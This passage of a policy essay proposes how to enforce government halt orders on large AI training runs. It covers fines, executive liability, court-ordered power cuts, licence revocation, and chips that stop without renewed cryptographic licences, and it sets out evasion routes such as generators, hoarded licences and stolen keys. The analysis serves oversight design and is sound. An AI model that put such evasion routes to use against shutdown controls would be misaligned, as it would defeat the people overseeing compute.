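A fixed fine also deters companies less as they grow. Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, so the maximum fine fell from 10.3 percent of its daily revenue to 9 percent.

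The fine looks heavier when measured against profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and 90 days of maximum fines would have added $1.8 billion to it. But a company with large reserves can absorb losses for a long time. OpenAI says it ended that quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to pay the maximum fine for almost 18 years.

The actual fine would probably be below the maximum. The Secretary of Homeland Security could impose it only after notice and a chance for a hearing, and would have to consider the company's good faith, its record and whether it had disclosed the breach. The company might also demand a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to impose fines for fraud. A safety regulator has a better argument, because in 1977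 the Court let workplace safety officials impose fines without a jury. The dispute could still take years.

The bill also forgives a minor breach or a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report but dangerous for a halt order, because an operator could keep running for 29 days by blaming a faulty breaker. That is long enough for the whole example site to do 10^26 FLOP. A defect should reduce the fine for disobeying a halt order, but should not excuse the breach.

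### What would deter

A fine deters a company if the company expects to lose more by disobeying than it gains. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is four days from finishing a training run when the director orders a 30-day suspension. If the developer ignores the order and finishes the model, it owes at most $80 million. If it obeys, the model arrives a month late, which would cost about $550 million, assuming the model would raise revenue by 10 percent.

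The fine would have to be about $138 million a day to cancel that gain, even if the developer were certain to pay in full. If the developer thought it had only an even chance of paying, the fine would have to be about $276 million a day. The 10 percent is a guess, but it suggests that a deterrent fine is closer to a full day's revenue than to a tenth of it. The European Union's AI Act already lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, which for this developer would be about $2 billion.

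The operator earns $2.9 million a day in rent from the tenant's 60,000 chips, so a $20 million fine would easily deter an operator acting alone. But the tenant could offer to pay the fine, and a developer that stood to lose $550 million would gain by paying even $80 million. The statute should make such promises unenforceable and fine the tenant directly. It should also count the whole corporate group's revenue when setting the tenant's fine, because otherwise a developer could rent its chips through a subsidiary with no revenue.

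Taking away what an operator gains by ignoring a halt order may deter violations better than a larger fine. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models that it had built with users' photos without proper consent. A licensing statute could similarly bar anyone from using or selling a checkpoint saved after the deadline in a halt order. Inspectors could identify the forbidden files from the hashes in the workload log. A developer could still evade the ban by hiding a copy abroad, but it would have trouble selling a model that its customers could not lawfully use.

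### Officers and judges

The threat of prison may deter executives even when their company treats fines as a business expense. The AI Kill Switch Act has no penalties for individual officers. The Atomic Energy Act makes some willful violations crimes, and American food law goes further. A supermarket chain's president was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse, and in *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to correct the problem and had not done so.

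That standard is too strict for a halt order, since an equipment failure may leave even a competent executive unable to stop a job. It would be fairer to punish only someone who knows an order is genuine and deliberately refuses to carry it out or tells others not to. Each operator and large tenant should name an executive with the power to stop jobs, so that nobody can later claim the decision was someone else's.

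If no executive is named as responsible, prosecutors may be able to charge only the staff. In the Davis-Besse nuclear plant case, juries convicted two of the plant's former engineers of concealing information from the NRC, and both received probation. Technicians who follow the written shutdown procedure should be immune from prosecution and dismissal, even if the chief executive orders them not to follow it.

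If the threat fails, the government can go to court. The bill would let the Attorney General sue over a violation that has happened, is happening or "is about to occur". A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the company first if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The statute should limit the court's first hearing to whether the suspension order is genuine and whether the job is still running. The hearing officer can examine the director's evidence within the seven days that the suspension clause allows.

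Judges can also punish defiance faster than an agency can. In 2023 a federal judge ordered Twitter to pay $50,000 a day, doubling daily, until it handed over records from Donald Trump's account. The fine had reached $350,000 by the time the company complied. A fine that started at $20 million and doubled daily would total $300 million after four days. Even that might not deter the developer in the example, but the judge could also jail an executive until the company obeyed.

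For a job that has only days or hours left, the judge should also authorize federal marshals to enter the site. They could bring an inspector and an electrician to open and lock the breakers for the named racks. Cutting power this way uses the same equipment as an ordinary shutdown and leaves the other 40,000 chips running. It depends on an accurate map of the breakers, which resident inspectors should check regularly.

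### Revoking a license

Telecommunications law shows what happens when a company breaks security promises tied to its license. Team Telecom, a group of agencies that includes the Justice and Homeland Security departments, obtains these promises from carriers in letters of assurance. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then makes them a condition of the carrier's license, as it did with Conterra's.

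In 2014 the agencies asked the commission to revoke the licenses of two companies that had broken commitments in such letters, ACT Telecommunications and Wypoint Telecom. Kelley Drye's *Team Telecom Seeks Revocation of Two Carriers' Section 214 Authorizations* (2014), a law firm's account, calls the requests "nearly unprecedented". ACT had not filed its annual certifications for 2012 and 2013, and its former lawyer could not reach anyone there. Wypoint's lawyer had been unable to find the company since 2012, and internet searches suggested that it had dissolved. The commission gave both companies two weeks to respond and said it would treat silence as an admission.

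StarVox Communications and Capital Telecommunications lost their international licenses in a similar way. According to the FCC's *StarVox Communications, Inc. and Capital Telecommunications, Inc* (2019), the Department of Homeland Security asked the commission to terminate the licenses in July 2018, which it did more than eight months later. Both companies appeared to have been inactive since 2008. An AI regulator that sends monthly test orders would notice an unreachable operator much sooner.

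These cases are weak evidence that revocation deters anyone, because the agencies were mostly pursuing companies that had apparently stopped operating and had no customers to protect. Oriishi argues in a conference paper that Team Telecom's more formal process has increased the risk of revocation, including for non-Chinese licensees. But the main case against a working company, the China Telecom revocation, shows little about how an ordinary American operator would fare, because the commission also relied on the danger of Chinese government control.

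Crowell & Moring's *Team Telecom recommends the FCC revoke China Telecom’s authorisations* (2020) explains that China Telecom's letter made breach of any condition an independent ground for revocation. The FCC separately terminated the company's international licenses for willfully breaking two of its five promises, breaches that the U.S. Department of Justice had discovered by monitoring compliance. With similar wording in its licenses, an AI regulator could revoke one for a breach without also proving that the operator was running a dangerous model. The wording should cover only willful breaches, so that a site could not be closed over a late form.

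#### A site that many customers need

Revoking the example site's license would end $4.8 million a day in rent and force every tenant to move. If the tenants' customers included hospitals or banks, the regulator would be under great pressure not to revoke it, and the operator would know that. The threat would be even less credible if other sites had no spare chips for the tenants to use.

The regulator can make the threat more believable by having milder penalties available. It could withdraw permission for large training runs while letting the 30,000 inference chips keep running, or forbid the operator to install new chips. It could also refuse the company licenses for other sites. Kelley Drye expected that a carrier that lost its license over broken assurances would be refused another or face much stricter conditions.

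Refusing future licenses seems the most credible of these threats, because no customer depends on a site that has not opened. It would also be expensive for a growing developer. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. A year's rent for the whole example site is only 2.5 percent of the amount due that year, so such a developer could survive losing this site much more easily than losing access to new ones.

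A site doesn't have to close when its operator is removed. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation often shuts it on a Friday and has another bank open its branches the following Monday. Similarly, a judge could appoint a receiver to run the example site for its remaining tenants until another company bought it. The receiver should have no power to give chips to the government, for the same reason that the suspension clause doesn't let any agency take over a site.

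### Cutting off the electricity

A utility can disconnect a data center within minutes by opening a switch at the substation. If the site had no other source of power, this would stop even an operator that had locked its doors. It would also stop innocent tenants' workloads, so it should come after an attempt to open the breakers for the named racks. The statute would have to authorize orders to disconnect and protect the utility from lawsuits for obeying them.

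Generators make disconnection much less useful. Suppose the example site stores enough diesel to run the whole site for two days. If the operator switched off the other tenants' chips to save fuel, the 60,000-chip run could continue for about 80 hours and do another 6.9×10^24 FLOP, a third of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Fuel deliveries could keep the run going indefinitely unless the court also stopped them.

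A site with its own gas-fired plant may not need power from the utility. According to Observer, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic agreed in September to $3.4 billion in commitments for gas-fired generators, but Reuters could not verify the report. If developers build many such plants, a halt order would have to cover the gas supplier too, and gas already in tanks or pipes could keep the site running for a while.

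The license should require the operator to list every power source and fuel tank, including those owned by tenants or contractors. Each generator and battery bank should have a manual disconnect that an inspector can reach and lock. Systems that must stay on during any shutdown, such as cooling and storage, would need a small, separate power supply.

### A draft enforcement clause

1. If a tenant has not stopped a job by the deadline in a halt order, the operator must cut power to the job's chips. A dispute with the tenant is no excuse.
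2. If the job is still running an hour after the deadline, the director may ask a federal judge to authorize marshals and inspectors to open and lock the breakers.
3. If they can't do so safely, the judge may order the utility and fuel suppliers to stop supplying the site.
4. The operator, tenant and developer may each owe up to one day's revenue of their corporate group for every day they willfully disobey. Nobody may agree to pay another company's fine.
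5. Nobody may use, sell or copy a checkpoint saved after the deadline without the regulator's permission.
6. A named executive who knowingly refuses a genuine order commits a crime. Staff who follow the shutdown procedure are immune.
7. Willful breach of any of the four license conditions is enough to revoke the license. The regulator must first consider withdrawing permission for large jobs, refusing new licenses or asking a judge to appoint a receiver.

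Most of this has to be in the statute, because a license can't create crimes or direct a judge. The Constitution forbids punitive fines grossly disproportionate to the offense, so the severe fines in the fourth paragraph should apply only to willful defiance of a halt order. If a hearing officer later finds that the director lacked adequate evidence, the companies should get their fines back. The executive should still face prosecution, because otherwise anyone with a plausible legal argument would be tempted to keep training.

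### Chips that stop without permission

Every method so far requires somebody to act against an unwilling company. A chip could instead be built to stop unless it receives regular permission to continue. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme in which each permission is a digital license for a set amount of computation. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number and stores the license issuer's public key in memory that the owner can't change.
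2. The issuer writes a license stating the chip's identity, a serial number and how much work the chip may do. It signs the license with a private key that only the issuer holds.
3. The chip uses the public key to check the signature. It rejects a license made out to another chip or one it has already used.
4. A meter on the chip counts its work, for example in clock cycles, the steps by which a processor keeps time.
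5. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until the operator loads a new license.

A day's allowance would be about 1.5×10^14 cycles, assuming a chip runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. To halt the tenant's run, the issuer would stop renewing licenses for the 60,000 chips running it and keep renewing the others.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusing to renew a chip's permission to run is the only reliable way to switch it off remotely. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could therefore block a shutdown command. Blocking a renewal would only make the chip stop sooner.

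Shorter licenses limit how much computing a site can do after the issuer refuses renewal. With 30-day licenses, the whole example site could still do a 10^26 FLOP run. Daily licenses would cut that to 3.5×10^24 FLOP, and hourly ones to 1.4×10^23. But with hourly licenses, a short failure at the issuer could stop every site, costing $200,000 an hour in rent at the example site alone. Daily licenses look like a fair compromise, if the issuer staggers their expiry so that a failure does not drop thousands of megawatts of load from the grid at once.

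A license that limits only how much work a chip does has another gap. An idle chip keeps its allowance, so an operator could save up unused licenses and use them after a halt order. An expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that the owner couldn't set back.

#### Flexible guarantees and their readiness

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. Trying to open the enclosure would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor could require a license only for large training runs, or enforce other rules such as a limit on total training computation.

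A basic set of uses could also stay available after a license lapsed. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights, which might protect small clusters or approved models running with specified safeguards. An ambulance service could then keep using its model during a halt, without anyone having to trust the operator to make the exception. But the issuer could not reliably correct a mistake in those rules later, and an approved model might turn out to be dangerous.

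This technology was not ready in 2025. O'Gara and colleagues called research on licensing AI chips "nascent", although Intel already sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their design was feasible but thought making it highly secure could take several years. Barnett and colleagues rated kill-switches for chips as technologically ready. That rating is easier to defend for a switch that the operator cooperates with than for one that has to resist the operator.

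A license drafted at the end of 2026 should therefore not depend on these chips. Locks, seals, cameras and modified network equipment could provide a weaker version on existing servers, as Petrie and colleagues suggest. A drafter could require the stronger version in new chips once independent testers had tried and failed to defeat it, and keep the circuit breakers as a second method.

The main weakness is that the chip's owner has physical access to it and plenty of time to tamper with it. An owner might interfere with the meter, defeat the part that slows the chip or extract a secret key. Chips without the feature, including those already sold, would be unaffected. The issuer is also a target. Someone who stole its private key could keep chips running that should have been halted, and an attacker who blocked renewals for long enough could stop the whole industry. This would bring back some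 of the danger that the manual shutdown procedure was designed to avoid.

#### Who holds the keys

The hardest dispute is over who issues the licenses. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could exert great power over the chips with very little effort. If one agency alone issued the licenses, it could close a critic's site by not renewing its license, and there would be no order to challenge. The statute should therefore require automatic renewal unless the director has issued a halt order under the suspension clause.

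Nvidia opposes kill switches in chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hackers and hostile actors could exploit them. The company also has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off. Both concerns are reasonable, and leaving the key with the manufacturer would not address either, because the government could still pressure the manufacturer.

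Splitting the license-signing key among several bodies would help. Petrie and colleagues describe licenses that any one of several governments could issue, and others that would need signatures from all or most of them. The same choice arises inside one country. If any one of three bodies could renew a license, no single official could close a site, but a thief would need only one key to keep it running. If all three had to sign, any one of them could close the site by refusing.

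Requiring two signatures out of three seems best for a domestic license. The regulator, the hearing officers and an independent technical body could each hold a key. Neither a regulator's director who wanted to punish a company nor a thief who stole one key could then act alone. Buyers abroad would still have reason to object because all three keyholders would be American, and they might accept the chips only if their own governments held some of the keys.
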